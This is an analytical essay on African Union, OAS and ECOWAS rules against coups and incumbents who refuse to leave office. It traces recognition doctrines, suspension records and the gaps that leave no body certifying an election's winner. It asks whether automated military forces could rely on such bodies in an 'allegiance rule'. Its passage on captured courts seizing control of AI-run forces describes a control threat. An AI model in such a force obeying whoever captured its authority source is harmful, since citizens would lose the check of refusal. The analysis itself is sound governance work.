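# Regional rules against unconstitutional changes of government, and whether automated forces could rely on them to identify an election's winner

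## Why look abroad to learn who lawfully governs a country?

Countries ordinarily settle for themselves who governs them. Voters choose, an electoral commission declares a result, a court hears complaints, and the armed forces take orders from the winner. Outside bodies matter when that process fails. The African Union, the Organization of American States (OAS) and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) have adopted rules against taking or keeping power by certain means, such as a coup or an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election. The African texts call this an unconstitutional change of government. A government that breaks the rules can lose its place at the organisation's meetings and face sanctions.

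*Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a Council on Foreign Relations handbook for American officials, puts the number of coups since 1950 at more than 490, including failed attempts. Coups are fairly easy to spot because soldiers have to move, but it is harder to tell who lawfully governs after a disputed election. Two people claim to be president, and so commander of the same army, and each has documents to support the claim. The bodies that ought to decide may have split, or one claimant may have appointed their members. An outgoing president who controls both the electoral commission and the constitutional court can obtain a ruling in his own favour that looks regular. An officer who wants to obey the law then has no source at home that both sides trust, so an outside body that neither claimant controls starts to look attractive. In such a crisis, the handbook's readers should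 find out early who controls the weapons and whether the security forces are united.

Human forces can divide because their members can refuse orders, so a claimant with a weak case has to worry that officers will stall and soldiers will go home. Much of that check disappears in automated forces, meaning military or police units in which AI systems do work that soldiers or officers could otherwise refuse to do. These systems act on an allegiance rule, an instruction written before the crisis that tells them whose orders count as lawful. If the rule points to a domestic court or commission, anyone who captures that body gains control of the whole force. This risk explains the interest in an external certifier, a body outside the country that people or machines inside it rely on to state who lawfully governs. The evidence on whether outsiders can do that job comes entirely from disputes over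 human armies.

### Observing, certifying, recognising, suspending

Outsiders can observe an election, certify its result, recognise a government or suspend a state. Only certification and recognition identify a winner or a ruler, though people often treat observation and suspension as if they did too.

Under the United Nations' *UN Electoral Assistance* (2022), a policy that applies across the UN system, election observers collect information by established methods and publish an assessment of how the election went. They generally refrain from commenting on whether the outcome is valid, and the policy describes observation as "not meant to validate the results or determine the legitimacy of the process". The observers' statement has no formal legal effect, but the UN concedes that the public often takes it as a judgment on whoever won, and asks missions to draft with that in mind. The UN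 itself rarely observes elections, and its last two missions were to Fiji in 2001 and Burundi in 2015. It leaves most of the work to others, including regional organisations such as the African Union, which endorsed the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), the code on which the UN bases its own methods. So the organisation that reports on an African election may also be the one that later decides on penalties.

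Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a particular election result is valid. National commissions certify results routinely. The UN can do so only if governments vote in the Security Council or the General Assembly to give it a mandate, so a losing candidate cannot obtain certification just by asking. A UN overview of its electoral work from August 2023 to July 2025 describes UN certification as extremely rare.

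Experts also disagree on what "certification" covers, as Namibia's 1989 independence election shows. A 1991 report by the United Nations Secretary-General cited Namibia as a case in which his Special Representative might have to certify every step of the process as well as the result. The 2022 policy classifies the same election as "supervision", a separate category in which the vote may go forward only as the UN approves each phase. Because of such overlaps, the UN wants each mandate to define its own terms. It also warns that a state may be giving up some sovereignty, and asks for broad public support in the country before it takes on such a role.

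Recognition is a decision by other states or organisations to treat someone as a country's lawful government. Each decides for itself, so their decisions can conflict.

Suspension bars a state's government from taking part in a regional organisation while the state's membership and duties continue. The 2000 Lomé Declaration of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the African Union's predecessor, states that a suspended country remains a member and must still contribute to the budget. Suspension shows that the organisation will not deal with a government, but it need not settle who should be in office instead.

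### What recognition brings

The most visible benefit of recognition abroad is a seat in international organisations. After Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971, both men sent delegations to the OAU's Council of Ministers. Kufuor (2002) reconstructs the dispute from press reports and earlier scholarship in *The OAU and the Recognition of Governments in Africa*. Obote's supporters argued that Amin might not control the whole country. Amin's supporters replied that the matter was settled because his delegates had already sat in a UN economic commission for Africa. The Council seated neither side. Guinea, Somalia and Zambia, all close to Obote, then held the organisation's three leading offices. By June Somalia and Zambia had lost theirs, and Amin's delegation took the seat without controversy. Kufuor attributes the change to who held the offices, though Amin had also had some months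 to consolidate control.

The next benefit is access to the state's money abroad. A state's foreign deposits and legal claims belong to the state, but someone has to sign for them, and a bank has to know whose signature to honour. Jessup (1931), in *The Estrada Doctrine*, asks who receives a payment that falls due to a state in the middle of a revolution. The same difficulty arises in court. Two authorities have claimed to represent Venezuela since 2019, and Bertot Triana (2021), in *Venezuela ante el CIADI en la disyuntiva de una dualidad representativa internacional*, examines which of them could speak for the country before ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between states and foreign investors.

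The most serious consequence of recognition is that it can determine whether foreign troops are in a country lawfully. As a general rule, a government may consent to foreign forces on its territory, which lawyers call intervention by invitation, but a faction that is not the government may not. Lawyers disagree about how far a government that has lost control of its country can still give valid consent, so recognition is decisive when control is in doubt. Foreign governments have also changed sides quickly. Jessup notes that in Brazil's revolution of 1930, the United States acted on a duty to support the sitting government just before the rebels won, and recognised the rebels shortly afterwards.

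An invitation to foreign troops is supposed to come from a government that already exists, but in Liberia in 1990 the states that sent the troops also helped to create the government that the troops protected. A rebel army had nearly destroyed the forces of President Samuel Doe when ECOWAS decided to intervene. ECOWAS then organised a conference of Liberian parties and interest groups, which formed an Interim Government of National Unity, and its troops protected that government in the capital, Monrovia. In three years the interim government had no army or police of its own, and even with the ECOWAS force it never held more than the city and its outskirts. The OAU seated its delegates anyway. Kufuor considers this wrong in law, because the interim government was just another faction, and one that relied on an outside force to press its claim. He suspects that the OAU gave in to West African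 governments afraid of similar uprisings at home.

### Tobar and Betancourt against Estrada

The traditional test for recognising a government is whether it has effective control of the country. The United States added conditions to this test in Latin America. An American law article, also called *The Estrada Doctrine*, lists control of the territory and the machinery of state, the public's acquiescence, and a willingness to honour international obligations. The first two are questions of fact, and neither depends on how the government came to power.

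In a letter of 15 March 1907, Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, urged the American republics to intervene "indirectly" in one another's internal conflicts, at the least by refusing to recognise governments that came from revolutions against the constitution (quoted in Salisbury, *Tobar Doctrine*). The Central American states wrote the idea into treaties that December and made it stricter in 1923.

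The 1923 treaty among five Central American republics proved awkward to apply. In December 1931, after a revolution in El Salvador, General Maximiliano Martínez assumed the presidency. He had been vice president, ordinarily the next in line, but also minister of war until a few days before the revolution. *Recognition of the Government of El Salvador* reports that the US State Department ruled him disqualified under the treaty because he had held the ministry, although the United States was not a party to it. Costa Rica and El Salvador denounced the treaty in 1932. Jessup reports a similar episode over Nicaragua, in which the State Department had to take a position on a disputed reading of the Nicaraguan constitution. When recognition depends on legality, a foreign ministry has to judge constitutional questions as a court would, and its ruling can decide who governs a small country. Jessup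 thought that revolutionary governments around the Caribbean had little chance of surviving without American recognition.

Rómulo Betancourt, who became president of Venezuela in February 1959, revived Tobar's idea in a stronger form. According to the historian Tomás Straka, writing in Americas Quarterly, Venezuela was to break diplomatic relations with any government that lacked democratic origins. The morning after his inauguration, Betancourt told an American delegation that Venezuela would ask the OAS to expel its dictatorships, and would itself leave if the OAS refused to expel the government of Rafael Trujillo, the Dominican dictator. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Caracas, Venezuela, February 14, 1959* (1959) records one American diplomat's warning that "bad" governments would feel as entitled to intervene as "good" ones. Thomas Dewey, the former governor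 of New York who led the delegation, asked who would judge when intervention was called for. Betancourt, by the American account, reasserted his position.

In the 1960s soldiers overthrew elected presidents in Argentina and Brazil in the name of fighting communism. Venezuela was itself under attack from guerrillas armed by Cuba, and it found it increasingly hard to condemn governments that shared its enemy. In the 1970s President Rafael Caldera ended Venezuela's practice of refusing relations with governments that had taken power in coups, though he kept the democratic rhetoric.

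Mexico had taken the opposite approach a generation earlier. On 27 September 1930 its foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, announced that Mexico would from then on keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit, without giving an opinion on whether a new government was legitimate. Estrada believed that judging another state's rulers subordinated that state to foreign opinion, and Mexico had itself been subjected to such judgments.

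Jessup sympathised with the doctrine but found it incomplete. He concluded that it would not always spare foreign governments a choice between rivals. If rebels held the capital and the old government held the rest of the country, for example, an ambassador would still have to decide which one to deal with. He also saw that the doctrine erased the difference between a change of president by ballot and a change by revolution.

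An army cannot use effective control to decide whom to obey after a disputed election, because control depends mostly on the army itself. If generals asked foreign governments whom to obey, and the answer was based on effective control, they would learn only whom they were already obeying. An outside verdict can guide a force only if it rests on something else, such as the vote. The Tobar and Betancourt doctrines also judge governments by something other than control, but Dewey's question still applies to them.

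### The African turn, 1963 to 2000

African governments at first shared Estrada's view that states should not judge the legitimacy of foreign governments. The 1963 charter of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) included the principle of non-interference in members' internal affairs, and the organisation usually gave a country's seat to whoever was in effective control. *A Club of Incumbents?* (Omorogbe, 2011) cites a count of 61 successful coups on the continent between 1963 and the end of 1989.

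The OAU's response to Ghana's 1966 coup set the pattern. Soldiers and police had overthrown Kwame Nkrumah, one of the OAU's founders, and when the junta's delegates arrived at the Council of Ministers, Guinea, Mali and Tanzania led the attempt to keep them out. They called the junta a foreign puppet but did not dispute that it ran Ghana. The Council seated the delegation, and several others walked out. Besides the legal reason for seating such governments, Kufuor gives a practical one. If the OAU had kept seats for ousted governments, it might have become an assembly of exiles who could neither carry out its resolutions nor pay their dues.

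Departures from the rule were temporary, and few had much to do with democracy. After Master Sergeant Samuel Doe seized power in Liberia in 1980, Nigeria kept his foreign minister out of an OAU summit in Lagos. Kufuor attributes this to presidents' fear of a coup by sergeants and corporals, since they had secured the loyalty only of their senior officers. The OAU seated Doe's government once it signalled an end to its executions. In 1982 Libya, as host, backed Chad's ousted president over Hissène Habré, who plainly controlled the country, arguing that Habré did not represent the people. Kufuor points out that hardly any government present would have met that standard.

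Regional practice changed in 1997, after army officers overthrew Sierra Leone's president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, on 25 May. He had won office in March 1996, in an election that formed part of a peace process. Within a week of the coup, the OAU's summit in Harare called for a return to constitutional government, encouraged ECOWAS to restore it, and urged all states not to recognise the junta. In February 1998 a Nigerian-led ECOWAS force drove the junta out and Kabbah returned to office.

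The OAU gave Kabbah's popular election as its reason, and Kufuor dates the policy of refusing to recognise those who overthrow constitutional democracies from this case. The case is a weaker precedent than it looks. ECOWAS troops and a militia loyal to Kabbah were contesting the country, so the junta would have struggled to meet the old test of control too. Nigeria, which led the effort to restore Kabbah, was itself under military rule. In October of the same year, Denis Sassou-Nguesso's forces won a civil war against the elected president of Congo-Brazzaville, and the OAU then welcomed Sassou-Nguesso at its meetings.

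In July 1999 the organisation's leaders, meeting in Algiers, told governments that had taken power unconstitutionally since the Harare summit to restore constitutional rule within a year. Omorogbe counts Congo-Brazzaville among these governments. A year later the leaders adopted the Lomé Declaration, which turned the reaction to Sierra Leone into a standing procedure. The declaration defines an unconstitutional change as the violent overthrow of an elected government by soldiers, mercenaries or rebels, or an incumbent's refusal to hand over power to the winning party after free, fair and regular elections.

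The organisation needs to know little more than that a coup has happened to apply the rule to it, but to apply the rule to an incumbent who will not leave, it has to know who won the election. The declaration makes no one responsible for finding that out. The OAU did instruct its Secretary-General to gather facts, but only in the six months after it had condemned the government concerned.

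## What do the three sets of rules say, and who decides?

### The African Union

The Lomé Declaration set a timetable for responding to an unconstitutional change of government. The OAU's chairman and Secretary-General were to condemn the change publicly and warn those responsible that the organisation would neither tolerate nor recognise it. The Central Organ, the OAU's committee of governments for handling conflicts, would then meet. The new rulers had up to six months to restore constitutional order, during which they were excluded from the organisation's main political meetings. If they refused, the OAU could add penalties aimed at the regime, such as visa denials, limits on contact between governments, and trade restrictions.

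In the OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, adopted at the same summit, the leaders deliberately restricted the definition to the declaration's four situations: the overthrow of an elected government by soldiers, mercenaries or rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to leave. The definition therefore didn't cover a coup against a dictator or a president who rewrote the constitution to prolong his own rule.

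A declaration carries less legal weight than a treaty, and this one gained most of its force through two treaties. The leaders signed the OAU's *Constitutive Act* (2001) at the Lomé summit in July 2000, and it took effect the following May, creating the African Union. Article 4(p) makes the rejection of unconstitutional changes a founding principle, alongside non-interference in other members' internal affairs. Under article 30, governments that "come to power through unconstitutional means" may not take part in the Union's activities. That wording describes a junta well, but it is a poor fit for an elected president who loses and stays on, because he came to power lawfully and only kept it unlawfully. The Act does not define "unconstitutional means". Article 26 sends disputes about the Act's interpretation to a Court of Justice or, until that court exists, to the Assembly, the meeting of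 all the heads of state.

The other treaty fills the gap in article 30. Under the African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, a 15-member council imposes sanctions whenever an unconstitutional change occurs, "as provided for in the Lome Declaration". The sanctions therefore apply to all four situations, including a refusal to leave office. The members agreed that the council acts on their behalf and that they will carry out its decisions.

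The Assembly elects the council's members, ten for two years and five for three. In choosing them, it is supposed to consider, among other things, whether a candidate country respects constitutional government. No state can keep an item off the council's agenda, and a member that is party to a situation must present its case and then leave the room. The council looks for consensus and, if it finds none, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all of them vote, seven governments can suspend a state on behalf of the continent. Meetings are closed unless the council chooses to open them, so the public may not hear the argument behind a decision.

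The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* (the African Charter) goes further than Lomé. Article 23 repeats the four situations and adds a fifth, any change to the constitution or other legal instruments that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". This rule prohibits constitutional coups, in which a ruler stays in power by changing the constitution or the election law, for example to remove a term limit. Article 23's list is also open-ended, since it begins with "inter alia", whereas the Lomé list of 2000 was closed.

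The fifth situation is the hardest to apply because the Charter does not define the principles of democratic change and never mentions term limits. Article 10 requires a national consensus for constitutional amendments, "obtained if need be, through referendum". A president who wins a referendum on abolishing his term limit can therefore cite article 10 in his defence while his opponents accuse him under article 23. The Peace and Security Council would have to choose between them without a definition.

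Article 25 sets the penalties. When the council "observes" an unconstitutional change and diplomacy has failed, it must suspend the state. Because the Charter puts suspension after diplomacy, rather than at the start as Lomé did, and drops the six-month limit, a government can delay suspension by keeping talks going. The Assembly may add punitive economic measures, and it must punish any member that it proves to have instigated or supported the change. Other parties to the Charter may not shelter the perpetrators, and a court of the Union may try them.

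Article 25(4) bars the perpetrators from the elections that restore democracy and from positions of responsibility in their state's political institutions. This forbids a familiar practice, in which a coup leader organises an election and wins it. The ban covers every kind of unconstitutional change, so it would also bar a defeated president who had refused to leave from standing in a rerun. But national officials approve the candidates, and they may owe their jobs to the man they are supposed to exclude. The Union can only keep the state suspended until "the situation that led to the suspension is resolved", and the Charter does not settle whether an election won by the coup leader resolves it.

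The Charter binds only the member states that have ratified or acceded to it. The council can still act against any other member on the four Lomé situations. The fifth situation and the ban on candidacies do not appear in the Lomé Declaration, the Constitutive Act or the council's protocol, so a government that has not joined the Charter has a good argument that they do not apply to it.

African officials know about some of these gaps. The African Union's *Accra Declaration on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa* (2022) came out of a forum of governments, regional blocs and civil society groups. The forum asked the Union to review the Lomé Declaration, finish its guidelines on amending constitutions, and set up sanctions graded by the gravity of the violation. It also wanted the council to apply the rules consistently and council members to meet the criteria for a seat. It was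 timid about assessments of whether a country lives up to constitutional principles, which the Union was to make only in consultation with that country and with its approval. The forum sent the text to the council and to a summit of heads of state, but could not change any rule itself.

### The Organization of American States

The OAS's *Protocol of Washington*, signed in December 1992, added an article to the organisation's charter on suspending members. A state can be suspended under it only if its "democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force" and diplomacy has failed. The General Assembly, in which all members sit, decides by a vote of two thirds of the member states. The amendment, whose full title is the *Protocol of Amendment to the Charter of the Organization of American States*, entered into force in September 1997 and binds the states that ratified it.

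The Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001 is much broader, but the OAS adopted it as a General Assembly resolution. In an essay for the Carter Center and the Andean Commission of Jurists, Nikken classes the Charter as a political accord without the precision of a treaty (Ayala Corao and Nikken Bellshaw-Hógg 2006, *Collective Defense of Democracy*).

The early steps in the Inter-American Democratic Charter depend on the government concerned. Under article 17, a government that believes its democratic process is at risk may ask for help. Under article 18, the Secretary General or the Permanent Council, where the members' representatives meet between assemblies, may arrange visits and other actions to analyse a situation, but only with the government's prior consent. Ayala calls this a veto and notes that some critics thought it would make the charter almost useless. It is unclear whether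 the government consents once or before each step. Nikken thinks this matters little in practice, because no remedy works without some cooperation from the government. After a disputed election, though, the government whose consent the OAS needs is often the one accused of fraud.

Article 20 does not require consent. Any member state or the Secretary General may call the Permanent Council into session over an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime" that seriously impairs democracy. According to Nikken, the Permanent Council can adopt resolutions by a simple majority, though the OAS prefers consensus. If its diplomacy fails, or the matter is urgent, the Council calls a special session of the General Assembly. Suspension under article 21 requires an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" and the votes of two-thirds of all member states, so an abstention or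 absence has the same effect as a vote against.

The charter does not define "alteration" or "interruption." Nikken's examples of an alteration are a government that flagrantly violates the constitution or destroys judicial independence, and Ayala's is a president who closes the legislature or the courts. A sudden overthrow is plainly an interruption. Nikken would add the abolition of elections, and also a slow accumulation of abuses that at some point destroys the essence of democracy. Both conclude that only the General Assembly can decide when an alteration or interruption has occurred, because only the Assembly can suspend a country. Ayala worried that leaving this judgment to governments would let hemispheric politics decide it, so he proposed that an independent panel, or a body such as the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, assess each situation against consistent indicators.

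None of the articles mentions an incumbent who refuses to hand over power after losing an election, so such a case would have to count as an alteration or an interruption. The incumbent could also argue from the treaty that nobody has overthrown a government by force, and that a resolution cannot widen a treaty's grounds for suspension. The other members could answer that they adopted the Democratic Charter expressly to clarify the founding charter, in line with the development of international law. *Democratic Legitimacy as a Criterion for Recognizing a Government*, a reply to the legal scholar Erika de Wet, contends that a rule of customary law is forming in the Americas under which governments need democratic legitimacy to earn recognition. Customary law grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, and it needs no signature. Even if the argument is right, each foreign government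 would still decide for itself whether another government meets the test.

The OAS defers to its member states on elections more than the other two organisations do. Member states are responsible for their own elections under article 23, and the OAS sends observers only at a state's request, after agreeing with its government on the scope of the mission.

### ECOWAS

The West African rules reach furthest into domestic politics. ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) opens with principles that all members share, including "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". The word "maintained" covers incumbents who refuse to leave office, whom article 30 of the African Union's Constitutive Act does not cover. Governments may not make substantial changes to electoral law in the six months before a vote unless most political actors agree.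 The bodies that run elections must be independent or neutral and have the confidence of all political actors. Article 9 requires the losing candidate to concede, by the legal deadline, to the one "finally declared the winner", and article 10 forbids those in power to harass the losers.

Article 13 requires ECOWAS's Executive Secretary, its chief official at the time, to send a fact-finding mission as any election approaches, and does not mention an invitation. The observers who follow must be independent people from other member states. They arrive at least 48 hours before the vote and stay until the authorities announce the results. They assess the election against both national law and universal principles, and may not make individual statements. All of them sign a report, which their leader must submit within 15 days of the mission's end. The Executive Secretary passes it, with comments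 if needed, to ECOWAS's Mediation and Security Council, which may recommend measures.

Unusually, the protocol also addresses the armed forces directly. They must be apolitical, loyal to the nation, and under the authority of "legally constituted civilian authorities". They may not use weapons to disperse non-violent demonstrations. Serving soldiers may not run for elective office, but this is much weaker than the African Charter's ban, since a coup leader can resign his commission and stand. Article 23 requires soldiers and police to study their own constitution, ECOWAS's principles, human rights and humanitarian law during training, and officers from different countries to train together. If governments carried this out, officers would at least have heard of the regional rules before a crisis.

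Article 45 is milder than these principles suggest. If democracy is "abruptly brought to an end by any means", or if there are massive human rights violations, ECOWAS may impose sanctions but does not have to. The Authority, the assembly of all the heads of state, decides whether to impose them. In rising order of severity, ECOWAS can refuse to back the state's candidates for international posts, refuse to hold meetings there, or suspend the state from its decision-making bodies. "Abruptly" poorly describes the case of a president who removes his term limit through parliament and wins again two years later. The protocol does not ban third terms. *ECOWAS Parliament Adopts Resolution Opposing Presidential Third Terms*, an article in the Gambian newspaper Foroyaa, reports that the regional legislature asked for a ban in 2025.

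A separate instrument, ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peacekeeping* (1999), governs the use of force. It allows collective action when someone overthrows or tries to overthrow a democratically elected government, and in "any other situation" that the Mediation and Security Council decides on. The council has nine members, six make a quorum, and decisions need two thirds of those present. On paper, four governments can therefore authorise a military mission, though they would still have to find the soldiers. Sanctions need the whole Authority, which by custom works through consensus, so even minor sanctions require wider agreement than force. GPPi's *ECOWAS in Crisis* (2025), a brief from a Berlin policy institute, urges the Authority to adopt formal voting on democracy and governance, and to set clear and transparent criteria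 for sanctions.

The 1999 protocol took effect provisionally on signature, while the 2001 protocol needed nine ratifications. A member can withdraw from either protocol with a year's notice. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have left ECOWAS itself, which now has 12 members according to the UN Development Programme's *West African leaders adopt Abuja Regional Action Agenda*. In ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026), issued after a July summit in Sierra Leone, the remaining members' leaders reiterated their "strict adherence" to the 2001 principles.

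### The procedures compared

| | African Union | OAS | ECOWAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A coup, mercenary intervention or rebel takeover against an elected government; an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing; for parties to the African Charter, also a constitutional coup | Overthrow of an elected government by force (treaty); "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" (Democratic Charter) | An abrupt end to democracy "by any means", or massive human rights violations |
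| **Who decides** | Peace and Security Council (15 governments) | General Assembly in special session (all members) | Authority (all heads of state); the nine-member Mediation and Security Council for military missions |
| **Vote** | Consensus, otherwise two thirds of members voting | Two thirds of all member states | Consensus by custom; two thirds of those present in the Mediation and Security Council |
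| **Deadline** | Up to six months to restore order under Lomé; none in the African Charter | None; diplomacy must fail first | None |
| **Penalty** | Suspension, then targeted sanctions; under the African Charter, also a ban on candidacies and possible trial | Suspension | Refusal to back candidates, refusal to hold meetings, suspension; separately, military intervention |

Governments decide under all three sets of rules. Only the African Union has a clear rule that a government under discussion must leave the room. The 1999 ECOWAS articles on the Mediation and Security Council's membership and voting contain no such rule, and at the OAS, the accused government's vote counts in the total.

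### Does any text appoint someone to determine the winner?

Article 23(4) of the African Union's charter punishes a government that refuses to give up power to "the winning party or candidate after free, fair and regular elections". Like the Lomé clause it repeats, it presupposes a known winner and a fair election. The incumbent can dispute either point. He can say that he won, or he can say the vote was too flawed to produce a winner and offer to hold another in a year or two.

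The requirement of a fair election can also protect a president who cheats. Suppose he stuffs ballot boxes, loses anyway because the opposition's lead was too large, and then refuses to leave office. Read literally, the clause does not cover his refusal, because the election was not free and fair. A sensible council would reject this reading, perhaps by relying on the open-ended list in article 23. But that would be a generous interpretation, and the president's allies on the council could insist on the literal wording.

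All three organisations leave the result itself to national institutions. The African Charter obliges its parties to set up impartial electoral bodies and timely procedures for election disputes, and its code of conduct commits politicians to accept the result or challenge it only through legal channels. The OAS makes each state responsible for its own elections. Article 9 of the ECOWAS rules requires the loser to concede to the candidate "finally declared the winner", following guidelines and a deadline set by "the law", which can only mean national law here. This arrangement works when an honest commission announces that the president has lost, because neighbouring governments can accept the announcement and press him to leave. But if the president controls the commission and the court, he is the candidate finally declared the winner, and article 9 requires the challenger who really won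 to concede to him.

Observers could in theory provide a check on captured institutions, but their instructions concern the quality of the election. An African Union team visits beforehand and tells the chairperson of the Commission, the Union's secretariat, whether conditions allow a free and fair vote. The observation mission then reports "within a reasonable time", which could mean after the inauguration. OAS missions must advise the Permanent Council if the conditions for a fair election do not exist. ECOWAS sets the only firm deadline, but its observers may leave once the authorities have announced the results, just when a dispute is likely to begin. No article directs any of these missions to check the count or name a winner. At best, their reports help answer one of the two questions, whether the election was fair. A finding that it was not makes it less clear who should govern.

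The Peace and Security Council comes closer to being able to determine who won an election. Its protocol allows it to set up committees of enquiry and seek legal and other expertise, so it could send people to examine polling stations' tally sheets. It is not obliged to do so, and the protocol describes these committees as consisting of "an individual State or group of States", so their members would again be governments.

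If the council did suspend a state under article 23(4), it would imply that somebody other than the incumbent had won, but it would not seat the winner's delegates. Under article 25(3), the Union must then maintain diplomatic contacts and take initiatives to restore democracy. It has no instruction to recognise the winner, and in practice its diplomats would often be talking to the incumbent who had refused to leave. Likewise, the OAS General Assembly determines whether the democratic order has been interrupted, and it can do so without deciding who is president.

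The courts in these texts have jobs other than identifying an election's winner. The African Union's court may try the perpetrators of an unconstitutional change, but that helps only after the crisis. In the 2001 protocol, ECOWAS's leaders undertook to let their Community Court hear human rights cases once national remedies had failed, but did not mention election results. The panel that Ayala proposed for the Americas would have assessed whether democracy had broken down, a related question that it could have answered without a count of the votes.

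ECOWAS's older protocol comes closest to providing for certification of elections. Under article 42 the organisation "shall be involved in the preparation, organisation and supervision of elections", and article 45 provides for help with the "management" of elections in a country where government authority is absent or seriously eroded. If ECOWAS read "supervision" as the UN does, it could withhold approval of a false result. But the protocol does not define supervision, and it presents the whole chapter containing these articles as peace-building. The 2001 articles that complement article 42 describe assistance and observation but no power of approval. None of the three regional organisations has given any office a standing mandate to certify results.

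Soldiers' duties depend on who lawfully holds office, but nobody is required to tell them who that is. An officer trained under article 23 of the 2001 protocol would know that he must obey the legally constituted civilian authorities and that nobody may keep power unconstitutionally. When two people claim to be president, he cannot apply either rule until somebody tells him which claim is valid, and the protocol does not specify whom to ask. Someone writing an allegiance rule for an automated force could copy both duties into it word for word, but would still have to choose the person or body whose statement settles who is president.

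## How evenly have the rules been enforced?

The three organisations have used their rules mostly against soldiers who seize power, and very rarely against presidents who refuse to leave office. Since its Peace and Security Council began work in March 2004, the African Union has suspended member states 22 times for unconstitutional changes of government. Soldiers or rebels had taken power in 21 of those cases. The exception was Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, where the president stayed in office after losing an election. The OAS has suspended only Honduras under its Democratic Charter. ECOWAS also suspends members after coups, but its economic sanctions and military threats have varied a good deal between coups.

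### The African Union's suspensions

*Dates of Suspension and Readmittance* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists ten African Union suspensions between 2005 and 2013. It leaves out Togo, which Omorogbe covers in detail. Eleven more suspensions followed between 2015 and 2025, and the Central African Republic's 2013 suspension ended after the list closed. The table counts days from the takeover to the council's decision, except for Côte d'Ivoire, where the count starts from the electoral commission's announcement of the result.

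| State | Suspended | Trigger | Days | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 25 Feb 2005 | Army installed the late president's son | 20 | May 2005, after the son won an election |
| Mauritania | 4 Aug 2005 | Coup | 1 | April 2007, after a civilian won an election |
| Mauritania | 9 Aug 2008 | Coup | 3 | July 2009, under a power-sharing deal; the coup leader won that month's election |
| Guinea | 29 Dec 2008 | Coup after the president's death | 6 | December 2010, after an election closed to the junta |
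| Madagascar | 20 Mar 2009 | President resigned under army pressure | 3 | January 2014, after an election in which the new ruler did not stand |
| Niger | 19 Feb 2010 | Coup | 1 | March 2011, after an election closed to the soldiers |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 9 Dec 2010 | President refused to leave | 7 | April 2011, after his arrest |
| Mali | 22 Mar 2012 | Coup | 1 | October 2012, under an interim civilian government |
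| Guinea-Bissau | 17 Apr 2012 | Coup | 5 | June 2014, after an election |
| Central African Republic | 25 Mar 2013 | Rebels took the capital | 1 | 2016, after an election |
| Egypt | 5 July 2013 | Coup | 2 | June 2014, after the coup leader won an election |
| Burkina Faso | Sept 2015 | Coup | 2 | The same month, when the coup collapsed |
| Sudan | June 2019 | Coup | 56 | September 2019, under a joint civilian and military government |
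| Mali | Aug 2020 | Coup | 1 | October 2020, under a transitional government |
| Mali | 1 June 2021 | Coup | 8 | In force |
| Guinea | Sept 2021 | Coup | 5 | January 2026, after the coup leader won an election |
| Sudan | Oct 2021 | Coup | 1 | In force |
| Burkina Faso | 31 Jan 2022 | Coup | 7 | In force |
| Niger | 14 Aug 2023 | Coup | 19 | In force |
| Gabon | 31 Aug 2023 | Coup | 1 | April 2025, after the coup leader won an election |
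| Madagascar | Oct 2025 | Coup | 1 | In force |
| Guinea-Bissau | Nov 2025 | Coup | 2 | In force |

The council acted within eight days in 19 of the 22 cases. It waited longest in Sudan in 2019, giving the generals almost two months to hand over power. It suspended the country in June, after what Political Geography Now (2020), a website that tracks changes in territory and membership, describes as a crackdown on protesters. In Niger in 2023, the council met on 14 August but did not announce its decision until 22 August, when neighbouring governments were still pressing the soldiers to back down. Gabon's coup came eight days after that announcement, and the council suspended the country the next day.

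Officials cite this record when critics call the African Union weak. Bankole Adeoye, its commissioner for peace and security, told reporters in February 2022 that it had never before suspended four countries within twelve months, according to DW. Independent observers partly agree. Political Geography Now's *AU Suspensions at All-time High* (2023) calls the organisation "stubbornly consistent" when soldiers directly overthrow a government. Soumahoro (2023), in *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa*, credits it with "an impressive record of taking action" but doubts that the action still prevents coups. Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali and Sudan asked in February 2023 for their suspensions to end, and the African Union refused.

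The council has even gone beyond its own texts to punish coups. It punished the October 2021 coup in Sudan, although the Lomé definition covers the overthrow of an elected government and the army had removed an unelected transitional one. It also suspended Mauritania in 2005 and Guinea in 2008, although neither had ratified the protocol that gives the council its powers. Omorogbe suggests that these two suspensions could be justified either because both states had signed the protocol and so had a duty not to undermine it, or because the council was only carrying out the Constitutive Act, which they had ratified.

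The African Union used to impose heavier penalties in addition to suspension. In 2009 and 2010 it ordered travel restrictions and asset freezes against the juntas of Mauritania and Guinea and the new regime in Madagascar. Ryan Cummings, a risk analyst quoted in ADF's *AU under scrutiny over inability to prevent wave of coups* (2025), regards suspension as the organisation's only remaining response to undemocratic acts.

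Six states were under suspension at the African Union's summit in February 2026, equalling the record set in August 2023: Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan. The *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026) from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, still listed Mali and Madagascar as suspended in March, and later reports confirm the other four. In Guinea-Bissau the junta has moved the elections due in December 2026 to November 2028. Sudan is contesting its suspension. Its foreign minister, quoted in allAfrica's *AU Commission Chairperson Expected to Visit Sudan to Discuss Membership*, argues that the army was correcting an untenable situation and that the prime minister it had removed later resigned in a fully constitutional way.

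### Takeovers without a suspension

In November 2017 Zimbabwe's army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home and sent soldiers into the capital. The generals denied that this was a coup and left him nominally in office. He resigned within a week, as parliament prepared to impeach him. Emmerson Mnangagwa, the vice-president he had just dismissed, replaced him. A Zimbabwean judge declared the army's action lawful, and the African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe.

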